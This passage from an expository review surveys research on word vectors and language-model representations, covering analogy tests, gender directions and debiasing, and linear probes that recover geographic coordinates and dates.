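Linzen also reversed the questions, which shouldn't affect accuracy if Athens and Greece differ in the same way as Oslo and Norway. Accuracy on common capitals fell from 90 to 53 per cent when the question asked for the capital instead of the country. For American cities and states, it fell from 69 to 17 per cent when the question asked for the city, which is less surprising, since a state has many cities.

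Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, used a broader test, the Bigger Analogy Test Set. Its 40 relations, with 50 word pairs each, make 98,000 questions, spread evenly over inflections (student, students), derived words (bake, baker), facts (Athens, Greece) and relations such as synonymy (sofa, couch). With GloVe vectors, accuracy was 59 per cent on inflections, 26 per cent on facts and 8 per cent on derived words. Accuracy fell as the distance between the start word's vector and the answer's vector grew.

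They also kept the start word fixed and changed the example. "Acquire is to reacquire as marry is to what?" should give "remarry", and so should the same question with tell and retell, or discover and rediscover. Of ten such examples, only apply and reapply gave "remarry". The others gave words such as "fiancée", "eloped" and "marrying". The distance from "marry" to "remarry" can't explain this, because it is the same in all ten questions, so the differences between the example words must point in different directions. The margins were small, though. With tell and retell, "betrothed" had a cosine of 0.51 and "remarry" had 0.49.

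### Measuring the differences themselves

*Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (2021) concludes that the standard test "is not a useful measure to begin with". That doesn't settle whether the directions exist. In *Analogies minus analogy test*, Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020) tried to separate that question from whether the test is a good measure.

They first worked out why the start word keeps ranking first. With vectors of length 1, the right answer ranks above the start word only if the dot product of the two differences (woman − man and queen − king) is greater than 1 minus the cosine between king and queen. When the two differences are equally long, the angle between them must be less than 60 degrees, which is a cosine above 0.5. In real vectors, the average cosine between the differences for word pairs that share a relation is much lower. But two unrelated directions in a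 space of 300 dimensions have a cosine near zero, so an average of 0.3 would still indicate a substantial shared direction, which the test without the rule is too strict to detect.

A positive average isn't enough either. If countries form one cluster and capitals another, the differences will be partly parallel even if countries are paired with the wrong capitals. Schluter makes the same point by imagining that the vectors of "Dane" and "Frenchman" are swapped. The nationalities still form a cluster, so the vectors score as well as before on similarity tests, but the analogies with "Danish" and "French" fail. Schluter argues that learning from contexts guarantees the clusters but not the pairing. The attribute model gives a reason to expect the pairing too, but only where its assumptions hold.

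Fournier and colleagues therefore compared true pairs with shuffled ones, such as France–Beijing and China–Paris. Their pairing consistency score is the probability that the cosine between the difference vectors of two true pairs is higher than the cosine between those of two shuffled pairs, so a score of 0.5 is chance level. They tested the Google News vectors on the Bigger Analogy Test Set.

| Relation type | Standard accuracy (%) | Accuracy, any word allowed (%) | Average cosine, true pairs | Average cosine, shuffled pairs | Pairing consistency |
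|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflections (student, students) | 68.6 | 9.9 | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Derived words (bake, baker) | 15.8 | 0.5 | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| Facts (Athens, Greece) | 19.8 | 20.3 | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| Word relations (sofa, couch) | 6.3 | 0.6 | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

All four types score above chance, so the vectors contain some regular pairing. It is strong for grammar and weak for facts, where shuffled pairs are nearly as parallel as true ones. Facts do slightly better than derived words on the standard test but score clearly lower on pairing consistency. Fournier and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to clustering. The change of rule probably doesn't lower the scores for facts, because some of their right answers are words in the question. For example, snow is to white as sugar is to white. The result also depends on the vectors. GloVe reached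 0.62 on facts, and Numberbatch, which draws on a knowledge base that people compiled, reached 0.67.

The "facts" category mixes capitals with animal sounds, people's occupations and male–female pairs such as actor and actress, so its low average doesn't show that gender is weakly paired.

### Using more than one pair

A single pair of words is a poor guide to a direction. Man and woman differ in gender, but also in ways peculiar to those two words. Averaging the differences of several pairs cancels some of these peculiarities. If the differences have an average cosine of 0.295 with one another, as they do for inflections, the average of ten has a cosine of about 0.49 with the difference of an eleventh pair. This is probably why Mikolov and colleagues gained about ten percentage points in accuracy when they replaced one example with the average of ten.

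Rogers and colleagues tested LRCos, a method that doesn't use the parallelogram. It trains a classifier on known female words (sister, wife, woman) and random other words, then looks for a word that is both close to king and likely to be in the female class. The classifier is a linear probe for a yes-or-no label, so it fits an axis directly. LRCos was much more accurate than the single-pair method, and its accuracy didn't drop when the question's words were allowed as answers. But it needs labelled examples and a coherent class of answers, so it can't handle synonyms. It too did worse when the answer lay far from the start word.

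Irrelevant information can also hide a direction. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, studied Llama-2-7b, a large language model whose internal vectors encode a word's spelling as well as its meaning. They transformed these vectors using weights from the parts of the model that copy word meanings. Accuracy on capital-city analogies rose from 47 to 80 per cent, with the question's words still allowed as answers. The search covered only the words in the task, which is much easier than searching a whole vocabulary. Still, the improvement suggests that the raw vectors contained more parallel structure than arithmetic on them revealed.

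Liu and colleagues also defend the parallelogram, using human ratings. They gave 846 analogies to six large language models and asked people to rate a large sample of the answers alongside earlier human ones. People preferred the models' answers on average, partly because those answers fit the parallelogram in GloVe vectors more closely. When the researchers adjusted the GloVe vectors to make the parallelograms more exact, the vectors predicted the ratings better. This is good evidence that people judge analogies roughly according to the parallelogram. It is weaker evidence about what training on text produces, because the researchers added the extra regularity after training.

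### From analogies to axes

A gender axis requires female words in general to lie further along some direction than male words, but it doesn't require queen to be the closest word to king − man + woman. A direction that separates countries from capitals is a real axis even if it doesn't match France with Paris. So failing the analogy test is weak evidence against an axis, and passing it is weak evidence for one unless the score clearly beats the nearest-neighbour baseline.

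A direction of meaning must also correctly place words that belong to no pair. On an axis of gender, "cousin" should fall between "uncle" and "aunt", and on an axis of size, "dog" should fall between "mouse" and "horse". Analogy questions have only right and wrong answers, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that the words in between are in the right order. Testing the order requires a measurement from outside the vectors, such as people's ratings or the share of women in an occupation, for words that weren't used to define the axis.

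## What does the gender axis contain?

Researchers have compared projections onto a gender axis with crowd ratings of how male or female a job seems, official counts of how many men and women hold it, and 1977 and 1990 surveys of gender stereotypes. The projections agree with all of these to some degree. But the measurements differ from one another, so the agreement doesn't settle what the axis measures.

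### Ten pairs and one direction

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues built the standard gender axis from ten word pairs: she–he, her–his, woman–man, Mary–John, herself–himself, daughter–son, mother–father, gal–guy, girl–boy and female–male. They took the 300-coordinate Google News vectors, kept 26,377 common words and scaled every vector to length 1.

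To test whether the pairs matched people's idea of gender, crowd workers supplied words that are gendered by definition, such as "waitress", and words that only carry a stereotype, such as "sewing". Each word was then classified by whether its vector was closer to the female or the male member of a pair. She–he classified 92 per cent of the definitional words and 89 per cent of the stereotyped ones correctly, so the same direction captures both kinds of gender association.

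The ten differences are not parallel, partly because words have other senses (people man a station and grandfather a regulation). Even "male" falls on the female side of the axis, perhaps because it appears in phrases like "male nurse". The researchers measured the spread of the differences around zero, not around their average, so the first principal component captures what the ten have in common. It accounted for most of the variance, whereas each component would account for roughly a tenth if the ten directions were random. *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?* (Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi, 2026) reports a share of about 48 per cent for the first component and nearly 80 per cent for the first five together.

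When every difference has length 1, this share is the average squared cosine between the differences and the component. A share of one half means a typical cosine of 0.71, or an angle of 45 degrees. That is far more agreement than chance would give, but half of what separates the words in a typical pair lies outside the axis.

Bolukbasi and colleagues next projected the names of occupations onto the she–he difference. Homemaker, nurse, receptionist and librarian were at the female end, and maestro, skipper, protege and philosopher were at the male end. Ten crowd workers judged whether each occupation was stereotypically female, male or neutral, and their ratings correlated with the projections at a Spearman's ρ of 0.51. The researchers call this correlation strong, but the ratings and projections still order many occupations differently. The Google News projections agreed much better with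 projections in GloVe vectors from a web crawl (0.81), so noise in one set of vectors doesn't explain most of the disagreement with the crowd.

Gender also makes up only a small part of these vectors. Across 327 occupations, the cosine with the gender direction averaged 0.08 in absolute value, compared with about 0.05 for two unrelated directions in 300 dimensions. At a cosine of 0.08, the gender direction accounts for less than 1 per cent of a vector's squared length.

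### The association test

Psychologists measure associations that people may not admit to with the Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly people sort words into paired categories. Most people are faster when flowers share a category with pleasant words than when insects do. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, replaced reaction times with cosines. The journal *Science* published the work in 2017. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) starts with a score for a single word w and two sets of words, A and B:

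s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B.

If A holds career words and B holds family words, a positive score means that w is closer to careers. The test compares two sets of target words, X and Y, such as male and female names:

effect size = [mean of s over X − mean of s over Y] / standard deviation of s over X and Y together.

Suppose two male names score 0.05 and 0.03, and two female names score −0.01 and −0.03. The means are 0.04 and −0.02, the standard deviation of all four scores is 0.032, and the effect size is 1.9. The largest possible effect size is 2. To get a p-value, the test splits the names into two equal groups in every possible way and counts how often the gap between their means is larger than the real one.

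The researchers took word lists from psychological studies and measured the associations between them in GloVe vectors, which were trained on 840 billion words and punctuation marks of web text. Male names were more associated with careers and female names with family, with an effect size of 1.81. Male words were more associated with maths and female words with arts (1.06), and the result was similar for science and arts (1.24). When 38,797 people took the career–family test, the effect size was 0.72. This isn't comparable with the 1.81 from the vectors, because one is scaled by the spread across people and the other by the spread across words.

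The test also measures only relative association. Every name on the list could be closer to career words than to family words, and the effect would still be large if the margin were wider for the male names. *ML-EAT* (2024) introduces a version with several levels because the traditional test returns only one effect size and one p-value.

The comparison with employment is more informative. Here A and B were eight female words (female, woman, girl, sister, she, her, hers, daughter) and their male counterparts. With vectors of length 1, the score s is the dot product of w with the average vector of A minus the average vector of B, which is another projection onto a gender axis. For 50 occupations, a version of the score had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of American workers in the job who were women in 2015. For 50 names that both sexes use, such as Kelly and Tracy, the correlation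 with the share of women among their bearers in the 1990 census was 0.84. The researchers built the axis without employment or census figures, so the correlations do not come from fitting it to them. However, they had to simplify some job titles, for example by turning "chemical engineer" into "engineer", and they dropped the fifth of the names whose vectors were least typical of names.

### A century of jobs

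*Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the agreement holds over time. The study averaged the vectors of words for women, did the same for men, and scored each occupation by how much closer it was to one average than to the other. In the Google News vectors, the scores and women's share of each occupation in 2015 had an R² of 0.499, or a correlation of about 0.71. This is well below the other study's 0.90, though the two studies used different vectors and lists of occupations.

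The historical comparison used nine embeddings, one for each decade of American text from the 1910s to the 1990s. In every decade, the scores correlated with the share of women in each occupation in the census, but R² was as low as 0.123. One line fitted to all the decades together reached 0.236, and allowing each decade its own adjustment raised this only to 0.298, so a given score corresponded to roughly the same share of women in 1920 as in 1980. On average, occupations moved towards the female side between the 1950s and the 1990s, as more women entered them.

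Adjectives gave a noisier result. People had rated 230 of them for their association with men or women in 1977 and again in 1990, and the R² between the ratings and the vectors was as low as 0.095. The pattern across all the adjectives is clearer than the results for individual words. The adjectives' gender associations changed more between the 1960s and the 1970s, at the height of the women's movement, than between any other neighbouring decades. "Hysterical" was among the five most female adjectives in 1920 and outside the top hundred by 1990. But Garg and colleagues warn against relying on single words, since "hysterical" is still more female than "emotional" in the Google News vectors.

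### Several things on one axis

An occupation's vector can lean female because women do the job or because people think of it as women's work. Garg and colleagues compared the two explanations using crowd ratings from Bolukbasi's team. The ratings alone had an R² of 0.655 with the vectors' scores, and employment shares alone had 0.452. When Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017) put both into one regression in the preprint, the ratings still predicted the scores but employment added nothing detectable. The published version instead reports that occupations the crowd rated as more female than their workforce also tended to score as more female in the vectors, with a correlation of 0.81. The axis therefore seems closer to what people believe about jobs than to who does them. The two can't be fully separated, because people's beliefs come partly from seeing who does the jobs.

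Text also doesn't represent the workforce accurately, because writers often leave out what readers assume. "Male nurse" is several times more common than "female nurse", so counting such phrases would make "nurse" look male. The vector for "nurse" still leans female because most writing about nurses doesn't use the phrase "male nurse".

Words that are female by definition, such as "queen", share the axis with words that only have female associations, such as "receptionist". Projection alone doesn't separate the two kinds. The difference is in the vectors, but finding it took labels. Bolukbasi and colleagues listed 218 gendered words with the help of dictionary definitions and fitted a linear classifier, which separated such words from the rest with 95 per cent accuracy in cross-validation, counting both classes equally.

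Grammar contributes too. When the researchers searched for the word whose difference from a given word was closest to the she–he direction, they almost always got "her", because pronouns are at the far end of the axis. In languages whose nouns have a gender, the effect extends to words for ordinary objects, such as the moon, which is masculine in German and feminine in Spanish, and the sun, which is the reverse. *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings* (2020) compares this effect with the career–family stereotype, using ten word2vec embeddings for each language and version of the text, and finds that the grammatical effect is larger. Job titles such as waiter and waitress may link grammar with stereotype. Lewis and Lupyan (2020) found, in data from 656,636 people, that the gender associations in 25 languages predicted the implicit associations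 of their speakers. Both were related to how much a language marks gender in words for occupations.

Finally, the gender axis reflects how often people write about men. "He" occurs 11.8 million times in the English Wikipedia and "she" 3.5 million times. Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, scored every word with the same formula as WEAT and found that very common words lean male. They then shuffled Wikipedia at random, which keeps each word's frequency but destroys its contexts, and trained new vectors. Common words still leaned male in both skip-gram and GloVe, and the lean grew with frequency. The vectors probably encode how common a word is, which brings frequent words closer to the frequent male pronouns. *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022) reports that making "he" rare enough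 in the text gave "war" and "battle" more female scores than "hostess" in GloVe.

Valentini and colleagues recommend a score that uses PMI directly. The score is the logarithm of how much more likely a word is to appear near female words than near male ones. It showed no clear dependence on word frequency, though it skewed slightly male throughout. It counts only direct co-occurrences, so it can miss associations that run through synonyms.

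### Taking the direction out

If the axis held all the information about gender, removing it would leave none. Bolukbasi and colleagues removed it from words that aren't gendered by definition. For a word vector v and a gender direction g of length 1, the new vector is

v′ = v − (v·g)g,

scaled back to length 1. They also adjusted pairs such as grandmother and grandfather so that every neutral word was equally close to both. Crowd workers had judged 19 per cent of the 150 best she–he analogies from the original vectors to be stereotypes, and the figure fell to 6 per cent. Scores on standard tests of similarity and analogy barely changed.

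In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested what was left. They took the 500 most male and the 500 most female words by the original projection, leaving out words like "mother", and ran *k*-means, which groups points around central points without using labels. The two groups matched the words' original leanings 92.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They then trained a classifier on 1,000 words to predict the original leaning of 4,000 others. They also ran both tests on GN-GloVe, a version of GloVe trained to concentrate gender in one coordinate so that users can delete it.

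| Test | Google News, original | Direction removed | GloVe, original | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups match original leaning (%) | 99.9 | 92.5 | 100 | 85.6 |
| Classifier predicts original leaning (%) | 98.3 | 88.9 | 98.7 | 96.5 |
| Correlation of a word's leaning with its neighbours' | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

The arithmetic makes this less surprising. Suppose the unit vectors for "nurse" and "receptionist" have a cosine of 0.5, and each has a projection of 0.3 on the gender direction. Removing that direction subtracts 0.09 from both their dot product and the product of their lengths, so their cosine becomes 0.41/0.91, or about 0.45. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

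Deleting the gender direction does not remove all the gender information from an embedding. In real text, words that lean female also tend to be about clothing, childbirth or care, and words that lean male about sport or war, so a classifier can infer the deleted coordinate from the topics. Deletion would work if gender affected co-occurrence independently of everything else, as in the attribute model, because one direction would then hold all the gender information. Gonen and Goldberg write that the direction provides a way to measure a word's gender association but "does not determine it".

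The tests used only words from the two extremes of the gender axis, such as "petite" and "breastfeeding" or "rookie" and "burly", so the accuracy would probably be lower for words nearer the middle. Gonen and Goldberg also compared the altered vectors only with the originals. Words at the two ends of any other direction, such as size, may be just as easy to sort after that direction is removed, in which case the result would be more about embeddings in general than about gender.

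Kresin and colleagues removed more directions from GloVe, word2vec and FastText, a variant of word2vec. Removing the first component brought the average projection of neutral words close to zero, which is nearly guaranteed because the projection is onto a gender direction. The WEAT associations fell more slowly and unevenly, and no single component accounted for them. Removing each further component changed more of the words' nearest neighbours, so deleting directions until no gender association remains would also destroy much of what makes the vectors useful.

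### Gender directions in language models

The same method works on large language models, even though they give a word a different vector in each sentence. An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, applied it to four small open models. They used nine of the original pairs, leaving out Mary and John because they wanted to test first names, and averaged each word's vectors over 6,000 sentences. The first component accounted for 32 to 42 per cent of the variance. They then trained classifiers to predict whether a first name belongs mostly to women or to men, using either the name's whole vector or only its projection. They scored the classifiers by the percentage of held-out names they got right.

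| Model | Whole vector | Projection on gender direction | Projection on random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.5 | 75.2 | 47.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.0 | 67.8 | 55.2 |
| OLMo-7B | 76.6 | 80.6 | 56.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65.7 | 70.6 | 55.6 |

In three of the four models, one number did at least as well as the whole vector. The rest of the vector may still contain information about gender, because the whole-vector classifier had thousands of weights and only about 330 names to learn from, so it probably fitted some noise.

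A name's position also moves with its context, towards the female end when "nurse" is nearby and towards the male end when "comedian" is. Researchers who want to remove bias then have to decide which shifts to keep. *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (2026) argues against deleting one fixed direction because doing so treats every word alike, which removes gender where a sentence is about a particular woman as well as where it reflects a stereotype.

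In more than 12 million prompts, An and colleagues also asked the models to guess people's occupations from biographies, changing only the first name. The models recognised female-dominated jobs more often when the name was female, and male-dominated jobs more often when it was male. But a name's projection had only a limited correlation with these changes in the answers, so the researchers don't consider projections a reliable way to detect bias.

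## How much geography do word vectors hold?

Geography in word vectors is easier to check than gender, because a city has one correct latitude, while the census figures, surveys and crowd ratings used to check a gender axis disagree with one another. Ordinary text rarely states a city's latitude, so any location information in the vectors has to come from the other words people use when they write about a place.

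### Maps from newspapers

*Language Encodes Geographical Information* (Louwerse and Zwaan, 2009), the earliest study here, built a map of 50 large American cities without using coordinates. It applied latent semantic analysis to samples of three to five million words from each of three American newspapers, computed the cosine between each pair of cities, and used multidimensional scaling to arrange the cities on a plane so that similar ones lay close together. One dimension of the plane correlated with longitude, at 0.61 for the *Wall Street Journal* and about 0.3 for the *New York Times* and the *Los Angeles Times*. The other correlated with latitude, at 0.32 to 0.44. When 28 students in Memphis marked the same cities on a blank square, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.83.

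Louwerse and Zwaan acknowledge that the method can produce a map with north and south or east and west swapped, so a person has to compare it with a real map to orient it.

Fitting a probe to known coordinates solves this and also extracts much more geographic information. Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, started from skip-gram vectors for 1,645 cities. The cosine between two cities' vectors correlated at only −0.45 with the distance between the cities. They then fitted a regression on some of the cities and used it to estimate the coordinates of others. Distances between the estimated positions correlated at 0.88 with the real distances. For countries the correlation was only 0.49, and some of the errors look cultural. The regression placed Nauru and French Polynesia in the Indian Ocean, near the Seychelles and Mauritius, presumably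 because people write about small tropical islands in much the same way.

Konkol, Brychcín and colleagues (2017), in *Geographical Evaluation of Word Embeddings*, fitted on 124 cities, tested on 316 others and measured the errors in kilometres. Latent semantic analysis had the smallest average error, 1,437 km. Skip-gram's was 1,985 km at best, and GloVe's was 2,604 km when trained on six billion words. Placing cities at random would give an average error of about 10,000 km. About a tenth of the cities had far larger errors than the rest, mostly because they share a name with something more famous. The vectors for Kobe and Bismarck, for example, strongly reflect the basketball player Kobe Bryant and Otto von Bismarck.

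Early language models were not consistently better than word2vec. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) compared word2vec with BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 on 3,527 cities. A linear probe's location estimates were off by an average of 3,447 km for word2vec, 3,077 km for the best language model and 4,498 km for the worst. The estimates usually had the right continent but weren't precise. Probes fitted to shuffled coordinates were off by about 6,900 km.

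### The same places, with and without a language model

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used much larger models and much more data. They collected 39,585 places from around the world and 37,539 historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000. They gave each name to Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta with 7 to 70 billion parameters. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which produces a new vector for every piece of a word. The researchers took the vector at the last piece of the name and fitted a ridge regression, a linear probe that chooses its weights W to minimise

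‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²,

where A is the table of vectors, Y holds the true coordinates or dates, and λ sets the penalty on large weights, which limits overfitting. On held-out names, R² was 0.88 to 0.91 for places and 0.79 to 0.84 for year of death, and it rose with the size of the model. More flexible nonlinear probes added little.

Gurnee and Tegmark asked whether language models learn "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" or coherent representations that reflect the real world. They took their results as evidence of coherent representations, which they saw as an ingredient of a world model.

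Barenholtz reran the experiment without a language model, using the same names, linear probe and split, which holds out about a fifth of the names. Each name's vector was the average of the static vectors of its words, which counts as statistics in Gurnee and Tegmark's framing. The probe reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for places and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death.

An average of word vectors can't distinguish Kobe the city from Kobe the player, so Barenholtz also tried Wikipedia2Vec, a program that gives every Wikipedia article its own static vector. It learns this vector by predicting which words appear around links to the article and which other articles it is linked with. The table compares the methods on the 5,984 held-out places and 4,707 held-out people that have such a vector. These places and people are easier than the rest for every method. Pythia-2.8B is an open language model with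 2.8 billion parameters.

| Source of the vectors | R², latitude / longitude | Median error (km) | R², year of death | Median error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| FastText, average of words | 0.59 / 0.62 | 3,038 | 0.62 | 160 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
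| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

The article vectors match Pythia on places by R² and are statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2-7B on year of death, but their median error in distance is larger than either model's. Half of Llama-2's predictions fall within 758 km of the right spot, about the distance from London to Zurich. For the article vectors the figure is 2,448 km, roughly London to Moscow. Pythia's median error is half that of the article vectors at the same R². Because R² depends on squared errors, Pythia must place most names fairly well and a minority very badly.

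Barenholtz points out that the comparison also favours article vectors in two ways. Each article vector is already tied to the right place, whereas a language model has to work out the place from its name. Article vectors are also trained on Wikipedia, which is where the place names came from. Barenholtz therefore presents them as proof that static associations can be enough, not as a fair competitor.

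The language models' advantage comes from processing the name in their layers. Before the first layer, Llama-2's vectors for the pieces of a name predict latitude and longitude no better than averaged word vectors do, even when the probe uses the average of all the pieces' vectors (0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude).

### Mostly countries and centuries

Gurnee and Tegmark raised an objection to their own result. Suppose a place's vector contains only one number per country, which is 1 for the country the place is in and 0 for the rest. A probe could still predict latitude well everywhere by giving each country's number a weight near that country's latitude, such as 65 for Norway, 43 for Italy and 0 for Kenya. The map would then be in the probe's weights, which came from the labels, rather than in the vectors.

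Barenholtz measured how well such a probe could do by assigning each held-out place the average coordinates of its country's places in the training data. R² was 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than for any of the language models. Countries are small compared with the globe, so a place's country accounts for nearly all the variation in latitude and longitude.

To test prediction within groups, Barenholtz subtracted each group's average from both the predictions and the true values, then correlated the remainders. A predictor based only on group membership scores 0 on this test.

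| Source of the vectors | Correlation within continents, latitude / longitude | Correlation within countries, latitude / longitude |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.33 / 0.14 | 0.06 / 0.05 |
| Word2vec | 0.39 / 0.18 | 0.08 / 0.06 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.64 / 0.33 | 0.20 / 0.12 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.80 / 0.50 | 0.35 / 0.23 |
| Average of the true country | 0.92 / 0.82 | 0 |

Word vectors barely order places within a country. Llama-2 does better, but not by enough to help its estimates. When Barenholtz replaced each of Llama-2's predictions with the average prediction for the place's country, which removes all ordering within countries, R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude.

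These figures probably understate what language models encode about locations within a country, because a single probe had to serve the whole world and nearly all the variation it was fitted to lies between countries. Barenholtz also removed everything in Llama-2's vectors that a linear formula could predict from the country, then fitted a new probe to the remainder. The new probe ordered places within countries with correlations of 0.55 and 0.53. Gurnee and Tegmark fitted separate probes to places in the United States and got an R² of 0.80 for Llama-2-7B. Barenholtz did not test word vectors on those places. Much of the American score may reflect only which state a place is in, and neither paper reports how well the state alone would predict location. For locations within New York City, R² was only 0.22.

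The dates show a similar pattern. Knowing the century someone died in gives an R² of 1.00 for year of death, and no method ordered people within centuries with a correlation above about 0.14. This comparison is less informative than the one for countries, because a century is itself a range of years, and in a data set that spans nearly 2,800 years, knowing the century leaves almost no variance to explain. Llama-2's median error is also close to a century, so it is unlikely to order people correctly within one.

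### The words that point east

Barenholtz looked for the words behind the signal by measuring how close the GloVe vectors of about 16,000 common words are to the vector of each place name. If a word is consistently closer to the names of eastern places than to those of western ones, its closeness will correlate with longitude.

Many of the words that lean east are British spellings, such as "learnt", "organising", "centred" and "privatisation". Words that lean west include the names of American universities and cities, such as "purdue", "baylor", "ucla" and "anaheim". British spellings probably lean east because writers in Britain, India, Kenya and Australia use them, and nearly all of these places lie east of the Americas. The southern end includes "mozambican", "madagascar", "australians" and "dengue". The northern end is a mix of words such as "theorem", "xerox" and "caterpillar", which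 Barenholtz does not try to interpret. The strongest correlations reach 0.45, although none of these words gives coordinates. Barenholtz picked the extremes from a large vocabulary, so the lists illustrate the signal but don't test it.

Barenholtz tested this in a second experiment by deleting the directions spanned by a category of words from the GloVe vectors, much as Bolukbasi and colleagues deleted gender, and refitting the probe. Deleting the directions for country names lowered R² for latitude by 0.095, compared with 0.032 for random words matched on frequency and other properties. Deleting the directions for words such as "north" and "south" lowered it by 0.013, no more than chance. Most of the signal remained even without the country-name directions, because it is spread thinly over much of the vocabulary.

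Gupta and colleagues could also predict a country's international calling code fairly well from its word2vec vector. Calling codes follow regions, with codes beginning with 2 mostly in Africa and codes beginning with 4 in western and northern Europe. The probe was picking up a country's region, so the result isn't evidence that word2vec has a model of the telephone system.

### Does a readable coordinate show a model of the world?

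Both sides of the dispute accept that a linear probe can read coordinates from a language model, but they disagree about what this shows. Barenholtz argues that static vectors pass the same tests, predicting coordinates accurately and succeeding on held-out names, so passing them cannot distinguish a model of the world from associations between words. The paper makes the same argument about decoding pain and emotion.

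Barenholtz acknowledges that language models are clearly more accurate than averaged word vectors and order places within continents much better. The largest model tested was Llama-2-7B, and larger ones might do more than sort places into countries. The paper also does not claim that language models lack a model of the world. Their extra accuracy could come from richer associations of the same kind as those in word vectors or from something different, and the comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations.

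Some of Gurnee and Tegmark's evidence is not part of this comparison. A probe shows that information is present in a model, but changing the model's internals can show whether the model uses it. They found single neurons in Llama-2 whose activity follows latitude, longitude or date. When they set one such neuron in the 7B model to zero, the model's predictions got worse mainly in sentences about Europe. After "Mount Etna, one of the tallest active volcanoes in", for example, it gave the right next word, "Europe", a much lower probability. Zeroing another neuron mainly hurt predictions of climate classifications, such as "tropical savanna". So the model uses these neurons, but "Europe" and "tropical savanna" are names of regions, which could come from a list of places as well as from a map. The test on dates comes closer to showing a scale, because fixing one neuron at different values changed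 the decade the model predicted for a famous song, a film and a book.

Static vectors have no such machinery, so a comparison with word2vec can't rule these findings out. Barenholtz does seem right on the narrower point that a high R² isn't evidence of a map, since a bare list of countries scores higher than any model in either paper.

### What a map does that a list of regions cannot

Louwerse and Zwaan recount a 1978 study in which people placed Reno, Nevada, east of San Diego, California, although Reno is further west. One explanation is that people group cities by state. Nevada lies east of California, so a list with one position per state would produce the same mistake. If this is right, human mental maps are partly lists of regions too, and a model that orders places badly within countries may still represent geography as well as people do.

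A map should also put an unfamiliar region in the right place relative to the others. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by fitting probes with one country left out. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Lower is better, and guessing gives 0.5. For Llama-2-70B, the score rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the probe had seen nothing from the country. The probe generally placed the missing countries in the right direction but not at the right spot. It could not have done this if the model had only a separate feature for each country, because it would have no weight for the missing one. Gurnee and Tegmark still call the evidence weak, since features for larger regions, such as Scandinavia or West Africa, would give the same result.

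Under random splits of the data, R² was 0.48 to 0.89. When Barenholtz left out whole continents, it was negative for every kind of vector, which is worse than guessing the average. The median error for American longitudes was then 142 degrees for GloVe and 153 for Llama-2-7B.

The longitude failure counts less against the models than it seems to, because longitude is circular. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) tests models for this circularity, which a linear probe ignores. Suppose some vectors contained a perfect globe, with every place at its true point on a sphere. A linear probe fitted to places spread evenly along the equator from 20° W to 180° E would predict about 60° E for a place at 85° W, an error of 145 degrees. A perfect globe would therefore fail the American test about as badly as GloVe and Llama-2 did.

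That explanation doesn't work for latitude, which is nearly a straight-line function of height on the globe, so a probe fitted on other continents should carry over to Europe. Yet Llama-2's median latitude error was 34 degrees when Europe was left out of the fitting and 54 degrees when Oceania was, compared with 3 degrees under random splits. GloVe's errors were 38 and 61 degrees. These results are the paper's best evidence that neither kind of vector contains a single global axis for latitude. Karkada and colleagues' theory, in which co-occurrence depends on the distance between places, predicts curved layouts instead.

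Other work looks for spatial structure without giving a probe any coordinates. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) groups a model's internal vectors for a grid of locations, then colours each square by its group. The grouping doesn't use coordinates, so if neighbouring squares share a colour, the spatial order comes from the model. For GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, the vectors obtained from text formed no coherent areas in either of the two cities studied.

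Newer models can also answer questions about coordinates directly, and they too do much better on countries than on cities. In *GPSBench* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right country for 96.8 per cent of coordinates and the right city for 23.0 per cent, and no model reached 25 per cent on cities. This is only weak evidence that the models lack an internal map, since many people who can read an atlas would do worse.

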